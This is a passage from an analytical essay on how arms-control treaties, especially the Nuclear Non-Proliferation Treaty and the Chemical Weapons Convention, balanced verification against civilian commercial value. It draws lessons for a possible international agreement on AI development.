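Almost all the scores are either high or low, so they can show that widespread technologies differ from niche ones, but not how much harder an agreement becomes as civilian use grows. This is a significant gap because AI is likely to spread gradually.

The dataset hardly tests civilian integration separately from military integration, which is a larger problem for the question of commercial value. Artillery has few civilian uses but counts as integrated because armies use it so widely. Chemical technology is used throughout the civilian economy but counts as niche because chemical weapons had narrow military roles. Vaynman and Volpe describe biological weapons in much the same way, yet they place biotechnology after 1953 in the dead zone. The results are therefore better evidence about military secrets than about trade secrets. Chemical companies pressed for limits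 on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and states still reached an agreement.

The coding may also count some evidence twice. Under the codebook, researchers scoring distinguishability note whether people at the time worried that military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. The same worries then count as evidence that poor distinguishability obstructed the talks. Governments that dislike a proposed treaty for other reasons have an incentive to complain about verification, and such complaints would make the theory look stronger than it is.

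Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that how easily civilian and military uses can be told apart depends on the country as well as the technology. Where a government can easily direct private firms, or where civilian and military industries are closely connected, foreigners have more reason to suspect a civilian product. Identical chip factories could look harmless in one country and threatening in another. Kot's evidence comes from a single case, American export controls on China, so it is unclear how far the argument applies elsewhere.

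The dataset's most important omission for AI is deliberate. Vaynman and Volpe include only weapons and weapon platforms. They exclude components, technologies that enable or enhance other weapons, support equipment and means of production. This removes semiconductors and high-performance computers, which are what a halt on frontier training would have to monitor. Both would score as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and Vaynman and Volpe know of no agreement, or even serious consideration of one, to limit them. (Export-control regimes cover such goods, but restrict only their sale abroad.)

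Including these technologies would have made the theory look more successful, but it would also have exaggerated the effect of verification problems, which is partly why Vaynman and Volpe left them out. States had little to gain from mutual restraint on semiconductors, and competition could benefit both sides. This is the Deadlock case of the two-state game, in which c exceeds r. The lack of treaties on chips is therefore very weak evidence about whether states could verify one if they wanted it. The same doubt applies to motor vehicles, which remain in the dataset as a dead-zone case, because few governments probably ever wanted a treaty limiting them.

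### Secrets and sales

Commercial value can obstruct an agreement in two ways: inspections may expose a company's secrets, and the agreement may forbid its products. Vaynman and Volpe's theory covers the first. The previous section's game covers the second, and it can take in both if each state also pays a cost s for what inspectors learn. When an agreement preserves a share a of the civilian value, both states prefer it to mutual development if

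(1 − a)c + s < r.

The two costs add up, but they need different remedies. States can reduce s through managed access (inspection rules that let a site shield secrets unrelated to compliance). They can also limit where inspectors go, as in Korea, or rely on their own intelligence. Even if these measures keep a company's secrets perfectly safe, the company still loses the sales of a forbidden product.

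A larger forbidden value makes cheating more tempting, as in the earlier game. But s does not change the temptation if a state still has to admit inspectors while it cheats, because it incurs s either way. Some of s may cancel out between rivals, because a trade secret that one country loses is a gain for the other. Exposed military weaknesses do not cancel out, because they make both countries easier to attack.

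Exempting more civilian AI use from a treaty can make the treaty harder to verify, so that states lose more secrets to inspectors. Take c = 7 and r = 5 again, and suppose that an agreement preserves half of the civilian value and that each state loses 1 unit in secrets. The total loss is 3.5 + 1 = 4.5, which is less than r, so both states would sign. If companies persuade the negotiators to preserve 80% of the value, the forbidden value falls to 1.4, but inspectors have far more lawful activity to check. If this raises the loss in secrets to 4, the total becomes 5.4, which is more than r, and neither state signs. These numbers are invented, and a well-chosen exemption might need hardly any extra inspection.

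Negotiators faced a similar choice with the Space Shuttle. A ban on flying it would have been easy to check, because nobody can hide a launch of that size, but the United States would have lost the use of it. Letting it fly preserved the civilian programme, but the Soviets could not tell what else the Shuttle might do in orbit.

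## How did the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leave room for nuclear industry?

Like the Space Shuttle, a uranium enrichment plant does lawful civilian work, but outsiders cannot see what else its owner might do with it. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own every such plant. The 1968 NPT left the plants with states and relied on inspectors to track the material inside. The treaty is the standard example of a peaceful-use bargain, in which states renounce a weapon and in return keep the civilian technology or get help acquiring it.

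### The 1946 plan

Five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency, wrote *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) for the State Department. They unanimously rejected the popular idea of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Peaceful and military atomic work share many steps, so inspectors would have to watch the whole process from the mine to the weapon. By one estimate, a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would question staff of every rank and see industrial secrets, and the consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone.

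*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed dividing the nuclear industry in two. An international authority would run any activity that could supply bomb material, either as it was or after small changes to a plant. This covered uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. The authority would also run research on atomic explosives. States and private firms could do the rest, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and science and running small research reactors and some power stations.

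Both the international authority and private firms would have run power stations. The consultants thought a private firm could safely run a reactor on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or mixed with material that made it hard to use in a bomb. A government that seized this fuel might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Only the authority's own reactors could make the fuel, and they would also have generated about half of all atomic power. The consultants opposed giving the authority a complete monopoly because it would disrupt American industrial practice so badly that an agreement might become unattainable.

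The plan's forbidden value was small, since the authority's reactors would have supplied electricity too. States would mainly have lost control over the plants.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, took a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946 and added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, while the United States wanted working controls before it gave up anything, and the talks failed. Soviet delegates also complained that the authority would interfere in their economy, but no country had a nuclear power station yet. The main dispute was over which side would have to trust the other first, so the failure is poor evidence that commerce blocks agreements.

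### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs, and secrecy had not stopped the technology from spreading. In December, President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency for civilian use, a plan that became known as Atoms for Peace. Congress opened nuclear technology to private firms and foreign partners in 1954, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957.

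The International Atomic Energy Agency never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described. The United States and other suppliers mostly offered reactors, fuel and training directly to individual countries in return for promises of peaceful use. Iran, for example, received an American research reactor, which started up in 1967. By the time negotiators drafted the NPT, national governments and companies already owned the civilian industry, so returning to the 1946 plan would have meant taking their plants away.

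### What the treaty forbids, checks and promises

Under Article II, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in manufacturing them. The ban also covers other nuclear explosive devices, including charges for digging canals, because a state could use them as bombs.

The treaty does not define "manufacture", so it leaves open how close to a bomb a state may come. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (Malin, 1967), a State Department briefing paper, included an official American interpretation that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, and that "nuclear weapons" meant bombs and warheads. In July 1968 William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, applied the same approach to civilian plants, telling the Senate that neither enrichment nor stockpiling material for a peaceful programme would violate Article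 II if both were under safeguards.

Article III requires each non-nuclear state to accept those safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use, and requires every party to insist on them when it exports nuclear material or specialised equipment. An early draft had applied the safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activities, but the April 1967 draft that Malin attached applied them to material instead. Safeguards on material are narrower than they sound, because a factory that builds enrichment machines but holds no uranium has no material to count.

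Article IV lets states keep their right to peaceful nuclear energy in return for complying with the treaty's bans. They may also take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and parties able to help are supposed to do so. In early March 1967, the draft covered peaceful uses only in a preamble paragraph, which had no binding force. By April, the drafters had moved a longer version into the main text.

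Article IV leaves suppliers a lot of discretion. It obliges them to cooperate but does not entitle any country to buy a particular plant, and it does not mention enrichment or reprocessing.

### Why enrichment and reprocessing stayed lawful

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Power stations typically need 3–5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%.

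A civilian plant does most of the work for a bomb, because the early stages have to remove the largest amount of unwanted uranium. Suppose that a plant discards its waste at 0.3% uranium-235. The standard formula for enrichment effort then gives these shares of the work needed to reach 90%:

| Enrichment reached | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|
| 4% | 66% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 60% | 98% |

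Reprocessing is the other route to a bomb. It chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the plutonium can go into new fuel or a weapon.

Banning enrichment and reprocessing outside the nuclear-weapon states would have made the treaty much easier to verify. It would also have left every other country dependent for fuel on a few suppliers, the same states that would keep their bombs. West Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were working on enrichment themselves. Many engineers also expected uranium to run short and reactors to run on recycled plutonium. If that happened, a ban on reprocessing would have stopped the industry's growth.

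Most of the value governments were protecting did not exist yet. In 1968 the world had around 10 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, which supplied roughly 1% of its electricity. In 1974 the IAEA forecast as much as 4,450 gigawatts by 2000, but only about 350 were in place by then. Capacity today is roughly 375 gigawatts, which supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. Uranium stayed plentiful, and plutonium-fuelled reactors never became competitive.

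Nuclear power became a large industry, but reprocessing contributed little to its value. The negotiators left reprocessing, one of the most dangerous activities, lawful partly because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong. They could not have known in 1968 that it was wrong, just as governments today cannot know what AI models that have not yet been trained would be worth.

### West Germany's objections

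West Germany had a strong nuclear industry and no nuclear weapons, so it had more to lose from inspections than most countries. The treaty would exempt the civilian plants of the nuclear-weapon states from inspection, including those of West Germany's American and British competitors. *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), a report by the State Department's head of intelligence, described a debate in Bonn that the American embassy thought was close to "raging".

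West German critics of the treaty feared that inspectors from Communist countries would steal industrial secrets. They also expected the Soviet Union to obstruct German research by alleging that civilian projects were secretly military. Others thought weapons programmes would produce useful civilian technology that countries without them would miss. The president of the Federation of German Industry and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker were among those concerned. Karl Wirtz, a reactor expert, told ministers that German research would not suffer without these spin-offs, and reportedly reassured most of them.

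American officials doubted that commerce was the main reason for West German opposition to the treaty. Hughes thought the deepest objections were political and military. They stemmed from an old West German fear that the United States and the Soviet Union would make a deal behind the country's back. Many West Germans also feared that the treaty would fix their country permanently below Britain and France. Malin attributed the opposition to a reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for good without progress on German reunification. In April, Hughes (1967), in *Has West Germany Decided to Try to Scuttle the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, suspected that Bonn might be trying to kill the treaty without taking the blame. By October, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Telegram 50379 to US Embassy Bonn, 'NPT'* (1967), West German demands went beyond the safeguards article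 to include a limited duration, protection against Soviet blackmail and non-recognition of East Germany.

These are the views of officials who wanted the treaty and had reason to play down objections to it. But the mix of demands fits their reading, because a government that cared only about trade secrets would not have needed a promise about East Germany.

The United States nevertheless addressed the commercial complaints. Malin reported that most of the recent changes to the draft responded directly to German requests. The April draft added the clause against hampering economic and technological development. It also encouraged inspectors to use instruments at "certain strategic points" instead of moving freely through a plant. At West Germany's suggestion, the drafters removed a clause that would have imposed IAEA safeguards automatically if the agency and Euratom, the European body that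 already inspected German plants, failed to reach a deal within three years. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA too, so that no competitor could complain of an unfair burden.

The agency then had to turn the treaty's general promises into rules. Member states negotiated a model agreement in 1970 and 1971, and the corrected text appeared as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under these rules:

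- A state may reject a proposed inspector.
- Inspectors can examine sensitive designs on the state's own premises, without taking copies away.
- A state can ask for a special accounting area around a secret step in the process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves without watching the step itself.
- The agency must protect any commercial secrets it learns.

The model agreement also caps routine inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium, the ceiling is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, in kilograms of plutonium. A plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg could receive at most about 2,700 inspector-days, the work of nine inspectors at the agency's rate of 300 days a year. The consultants of 1946 had expected to need 300 people at one enrichment plant.

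West Germany signed the treaty in November 1969, after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and ratified it in 1975, after the agency reached an agreement with Euratom. The safeguards rules probably made ratification easier, but they don't fully explain the change, because Brandt also wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and cared less than his opponents about keeping the option of building nuclear weapons.

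### How inspectors count plutonium

The limits on inspectors' access made accounting the centre of the system. An IAEA paper describes a shift from guarding particular facilities to verifying nuclear material throughout a country's fuel cycle. The operator measures everything that enters and leaves, and periodically takes stock. Inspectors check the measurements and calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

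The answer would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were lost, but measurements are never perfect, partly because plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in acid, stuck in pipes and mixed with waste.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives 1% as the expected measurement uncertainty for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. It defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, the uncertainty is 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

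The problem is worse than this, because the 1% is a standard deviation, and a plant will often be off by that much even when nothing has been stolen. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a theft and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 264 kg, which is enough for about 33 bombs.

Inspectors can reduce the uncertainty by taking stock more often. A month's throughput is 667 kg, so with monthly checks and the same assumptions, the uncertainty falls to about 7 kg and the detectable loss to about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and a thief could take less than that each month. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and measurements during operation, which make theft much harder but leave the accounts inexact. At Britain's THORP reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about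 160 kg of plutonium for months before anyone noticed in 2005, though none of it left the building.

A state could also avoid the accounts altogether. Iraq had a safeguards agreement but ran a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site that inspectors regularly visited. Safeguards had focused mainly on what states declared, according to an IAEA description of the system. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but states can choose whether to accept it. The earlier limits on inspections had protected companies and governments from prying but also made it easier for Iraq to hide its work.

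### Did the bargain buy restraint?

Almost every country has joined the NPT, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. It is unclear how much of this restraint the peaceful-use bargain explains, because access to civilian nuclear technology was not strictly limited to members. India received reactors without joining, and later won access to the world nuclear market while keeping its bombs. Many members had never wanted a bomb, and others never built a nuclear power station.

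Alliances and pressure seem to explain more of the difficult cases. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that the United States made West Germany accept the treaty by threatening to withdraw its military protection. South Korea had already ratified the treaty, in 1975, when the United States pressed it to cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the security relationship and American financing for a power reactor, and South Korea gave up the plant.

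The South Korean case shows that the two explanations overlap, since part of the threat was commercial. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds more generally that a civilian programme improves a country's ability to build a bomb, but also attracts foreign attention and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. A government with reactors to fuel has more to lose if suppliers cut it off. In the two-state game, civilian industry can therefore raise the penalty for cheating. This only works if the cheater's industry depends on other countries, and the leading nuclear suppliers' industries mostly did not.

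Allowing civilian nuclear power seems to have removed an objection to the treaty more than it gave countries a reason to sign. West Germany or Japan would hardly have accepted a ban on reactors, but once the treaty let them keep their reactors, their decision depended on security and status.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and called the test a peaceful explosion. India had not joined the treaty, so the test was a failure of Atoms for Peace more than of Article IV. North Korea's case reflects worse on the treaty, because North Korea had joined in 1985. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, using plutonium from a reactor it had described as civilian.

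Statistical studies disagree about how typical these cases are. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) attributes the danger to a narrower category of sensitive help, such as bomb designs, weapons-grade material and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) also finds a link between weapons programmes and the IAEA's technical aid on the fuel cycle.

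Cause and effect are hard to separate because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, and researchers cannot observe its private intentions. Still, the results are consistent with the physics, since training doctors to use radioactive tracers does little for a weapons programme, while an enrichment plant does a great deal. The consultants of 1946 had made much the same distinction, which the treaty removed.

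### Iran and the right to enrich

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an exile group exposed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran has defended enrichment as a peaceful right ever since. The newspaper Iran Daily bases this claim on Article IV, which recognizes an "inalienable right" to research, develop and use nuclear energy. Western governments reply that the right depends on complying with the treaty, and that the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006. Article IV gives both sides some support, because it makes the right conditional but doesn't say whether the right includes enrichment.

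A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment without settling this argument. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had, by the IAEA's estimate, about 440 kg at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

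Israeli and American strikes that month destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended most of the inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had still not admitted inspectors to the bombed sites or accounted for its highly enriched uranium. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the attack. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

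A second war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), a ceasefire took effect in April, and in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that allowed 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. The deadline passed on 17 August without an agreement. Iran has refused to give up enrichment (Liebergen, *Iran's uranium enrichment explained*, 2026) or to send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). On 5 December its foreign minister said that talks could resume if Washington was serious (Xinhua, 2026).

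Iran may also leave the treaty, which it can do with only three months' notice. In September a senior security official said the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). In November the head of a parliamentary committee said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision from the leadership, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported.

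Lost sales explain little of the dispute over Iran's enrichment. Iran's only working nuclear power station, Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel, so Iran would lose hardly any electricity at present if enrichment were banned. Iran does have a civilian reason to enrich at home, because it invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and never received any fuel from it, which gives it reason to distrust foreign suppliers. But no power programme of Iran's size needed 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. As in West Germany, the commercial case for keeping the technology is real but small, and Iran's government has gone through two wars without giving up enrichment.

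## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention leave room for the chemical industry?

Nuclear inspectors can focus on uranium and plutonium because few businesses handle either. Chemicals that could be used in weapons also go into plastics, pesticides, medicines and pen ink, and nobody could account for every kilogram. The negotiators who finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 therefore banned toxic chemicals only when they were intended for weapons. They left nearly all chemicals lawful for industry and gave inspectors the right to visit some of the factories.

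### A ban on purposes

Article II allows toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them, only in types and quantities that fit a permitted purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that do not depend on their toxicity, such as in rocket fuel.

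Quantity is the easiest part to check. Doctors have used nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas, to treat cancer, so a hospital has an obvious reason to keep a few grams of it, while an army depot has no obvious reason to keep ten tonnes.

According to the US *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, the convention's definition of chemical weapons is deliberately broad enough to cover "all known, unknown and future toxic chemicals". A list of banned substances would have been simpler, but a government could have evaded it by inventing a new poison.

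In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from a frog. Epibatidine is on none of the treaty's lists, but the OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people. Laboratories had made epibatidine since the 1990s in the hope of finding a painkiller, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), but gave up because an overdose was too likely. If they had succeeded, the same molecule could have been both a lawful medicine and a weapon.

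The general purpose criterion is also why the treaty regulates the chemical industry instead of exempting it. If industry were exempt, a government could make nerve gas in a pesticide plant and claim the production was commercial. Under the criterion, the plant is lawful only while it is used for a lawful purpose, so someone has to check how it is used.

A rule that bans a product only for certain purposes is easy to break, because the product stays on sale. The convention bans tear gas in war, but the OPCW has confirmed several times that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS, a common type of tear gas.

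### Schedules and thresholds

The criterion applies to every chemical, but inspectors need to know where to look. Three lists, called schedules, and a broad category of unlisted organic chemicals determine which factories must report their work and which ones inspectors may visit.

| | Examples | Factories report above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g | 100 g |
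| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Much of the rest of the industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in pen ink and textile dyeing, and it can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Suppose an ink company uses 6 tonnes of it a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII* requires the company to declare how much it used, imported and exported, and for what purpose, and to forecast the next year's use. The company receives no routine inspections because it uses less than 10 tonnes.

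If the company expands to 12 tonnes, inspectors should make a first visit within a year. They give the government at least 48 hours' notice, may stay for 96 hours, and can come no more than twice a year. They compare the company's records with its declaration, follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the reaction vessels, and take samples to check that nobody is making mustard gas. The OPCW and the government then normally sign a facility agreement, which sets out what inspectors will see on later visits. Since 2000, the treaty has also barred the company from selling thiodiglycol to any country outside it.

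A factory with just under 10 tonnes of precursor could in principle supply a similar weight of mustard gas without ever receiving a routine inspection. That would be a horrifying amount in the hands of a terrorist group, but the negotiators set the thresholds with armies in mind, and for an army it is small. Iraq later declared that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, mostly against Iran.

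Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. Manufacturers now make millions of tonnes of it a year, mainly as an ingredient for foams and hard plastics. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* requires only producers, not buyers, to declare phosgene. Producers report their output in broad ranges, the highest being "above 100,000 tonnes". Inspectors give five days' notice and stay for one day, unless both sides agree to extend the visit. Exports to countries outside the treaty remain lawful if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use.

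The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates phosgene more lightly than thiodiglycol, even though only phosgene is ready to use as a weapon. One reason is that modern gas masks stop phosgene fairly well. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, a US government guide for companies, describes the treaty's schedules as roughly based on how much commercial use a chemical has. So the negotiators settled for weaker controls on dangerous chemicals that were worth a great deal to industry.

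The convention also limits the number of visits. Each country's yearly limit for Schedule 3 and unlisted plants is three visits plus 5% of the number of such sites, up to a maximum of 20, which a country reaches at 340 sites. In 1997 American officials expected to declare about 2,000 sites, nearly all in these two categories, so inspectors could visit the average site only about once a century.

Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year worldwide. It planned 210 for 2026, and its budget provides for a return to 241 in 2027, according to India's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025). In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed the increase and called industry verification a cornerstone of the convention. The number may still change, as CBW Events' online archive, *OPCW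 institutional documents*, lists a further decision on the 2027 budget in October 2026.

### Managed access and challenge inspections

The treaty protects trade secrets through managed access. An American company may cover equipment that has nothing to do with compliance, black out parts of documents, log off its computers and plan the inspectors' route around sensitive areas. It has to identify its secrets first, because officials treat information as confidential only if the company has told them it is.

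Managed access matters most in a challenge inspection, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, last updated in 2004, explains how one would work in the United States. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a frivolous or abusive request, which takes a three-quarters majority. If it does not, the government gets 12 hours' warning before the inspectors land and must begin recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after they land.

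The two sides then negotiate the boundary of the area. If they have not agreed after 72 hours, the host's proposal becomes final, though it has to include the whole area that the accuser named. The host must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their landing, and they have 84 hours to inspect. The host can restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of opening all of them, and in exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to a room. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides is not used for anything the treaty bans.

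On this timetable, five days can pass between the first warning and entry, which gives a cheat time to move equipment but perhaps not to remove every trace. In one trial that a government laboratory described to the Senate in 1997, chemists could still detect a batch of a chemical at least three weeks after production ended.

Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work in a real dispute. None had taken place by May 2004, and none is publicly known to have taken place since. A government that requests one makes a public accusation and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

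### How industry helped write the rules

Detailed talks began in 1980, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons. In 1984 the United States proposed a draft with very intrusive inspections, partly because it doubted that the Soviet Union would accept them. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their own weapons laboratories and in private factories. Britain ran practice inspections at its military sites and concluded that hosts could protect their secrets without making the visits useless. Managed access grew largely out of that work.

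Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, told senators in 1997 that the American chemical industry had worked on the treaty for close to 20 years. It had helped write the procedures for record-keeping and inspections and then tested them repeatedly at real plants. Its top priority was to protect confidential business information, and Webber credited Will Carpenter of Monsanto, a large chemical company, as one of the leaders of the effort. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, chemical companies from many countries publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons.

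Webber wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, so he had reason to present the industry as a good partner, but the treaty's text supports much of his account. The limit on visits, the broad production ranges and the facility agreements all protect companies, and most of them make inspectors' work harder. Joe Biden was then a senator for Delaware, where chemicals made up about half of manufacturing. In the hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), he listed other exemptions for oil refineries, explosives makers, plastics and products of biological processes, such as beer.

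### Why large producers wanted the treaty

The chemical industry supported the treaty partly to protect its reputation. Chemical companies did not make nerve gas for sale, but Iraq had built its arsenal with ingredients and equipment from Western suppliers. An American firm, Alcolac, pleaded guilty in 1989 to illegally exporting thiodiglycol. Webber told the senators that the industry had a special responsibility to prevent such diversions, and was outraged at suggestions that it supported the treaty to sell dangerous chemicals to rogue states.

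Large producers also had little reason to fear more paperwork. They already dealt with environmental and safety inspectors and with what Webber called the toughest export controls in the world. The treaty would make foreign competitors meet similar standards. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary who opposed ratification, pointed out that regulation can help large companies because smaller rivals find it harder to bear.

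The industry's strongest commercial reason to support the treaty was its rule on trade with non-members. If the United States stayed out, members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with it after three years and demand certificates before selling it Schedule 3 chemicals. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House fact sheet hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, cites the association's estimate that such restrictions put $600 million a year in sales at risk. American negotiators under Presidents Reagan and Bush had insisted on these penalties to put pressure on other countries.

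The industry estimated that $600 million in sales was at risk, only about 1% of its exports, which Webber put at more than $60 billion a year. But inspections would have cost much less than that. Officials expected about 40 routine inspections a year at American commercial sites. Even at $500,000 each, the highest figure that opponents gave, they would have cost $20 million a year, a thirtieth of the sales at risk. The industry's estimate may be too high, but even a tenth of it would exceed the cost of inspections.

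In the two-state game, a large civilian industry made restraint less attractive because the agreement banned the industry's products. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the industry's products stayed legal and producers in countries that didn't join lost markets, so countries with larger chemical industries had more reason to join. This incentive depended on enough of their customers being in member countries already. By late 1996, 65 countries had ratified the treaty, enough for it to take effect in April 1997 whether or not the United States joined.

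### The opponents' case

Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate committee, called the treaty dangerously flawed and gave its critics a full hearing on 15 April 1997. The publisher Steve Forbes warned that it would burden up to 8,000 companies, including cosmetics firms, brewers and makers of pen ink. The government put the number at about 2,000, of which some 1,800 would only have to fill in a short form giving a plant's location and the range of its output.

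Some of the fears were mistaken. Wayne Spears, who owned a plastic pipe-fittings company with 1,100 workers, said he would put off a large expansion because of the treaty. Biden replied that the company was entirely exempt from inspection. It was exempt only from routine inspections, since a member country could request a challenge inspection anywhere.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, made a better argument. Dixie made small batches of specialised chemicals with methods it had developed itself, so an inspector who saw its temperatures, pressures and catalysts could learn most of what made the company competitive. Inspectors would learn little from large companies, which produce standard chemicals with methods that anyone can license. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, promised to negotiate an agreement that would keep inspectors away from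 sensitive parts of the plant, and noted that plants like Dixie's would not be inspected for at least three years. Biden compared the odds of an inspection to those of winning the lottery.

Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, had experimental evidence that inspections could expose secrets. In one mock inspection, chemists collected soil and water a few metres from buildings where rocket propellant was made, and identified some of the secret ingredients without going inside. At an ordinary chemical plant, outdoor samples revealed the product and some details of how it was made. Bailey added that a spy could take samples with a handkerchief, and that traces would remain in the inspectors' own instruments even after cleaning.

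These experiments show that inspections can expose secrets. They are weaker evidence of how often this would happen under the treaty, because the propellant tests used several techniques that inspectors would not need, and hosts can limit analysis to listed chemicals. But Bailey was right that a host would struggle to notice a determined thief.

Not all small firms agreed with the critics. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 260 members were mostly small, supported ratification, and a third of the companies in Webber's association had sales below $100 million. At Sterling Chemicals, one executive signed the industry's letter of support, while another wrote to Helms on the same date expressing serious misgivings about secrecy and cost.

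The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. One of its conditions was that no sample taken in the United States could go abroad for analysis. A 1998 law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. These provisions protect companies and government laboratories, but they give other countries an excuse to adopt similar ones.

### What inspections later showed

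The OPCW has since carried out more than 3,000 industry inspections. The four inspections that brought the total to 3,000 found the sites in compliance, according to a press release in Diplomat Magazine. Routine inspections have found errors in declarations, but none is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. There is also no well-known case of an inspector stealing a trade secret.

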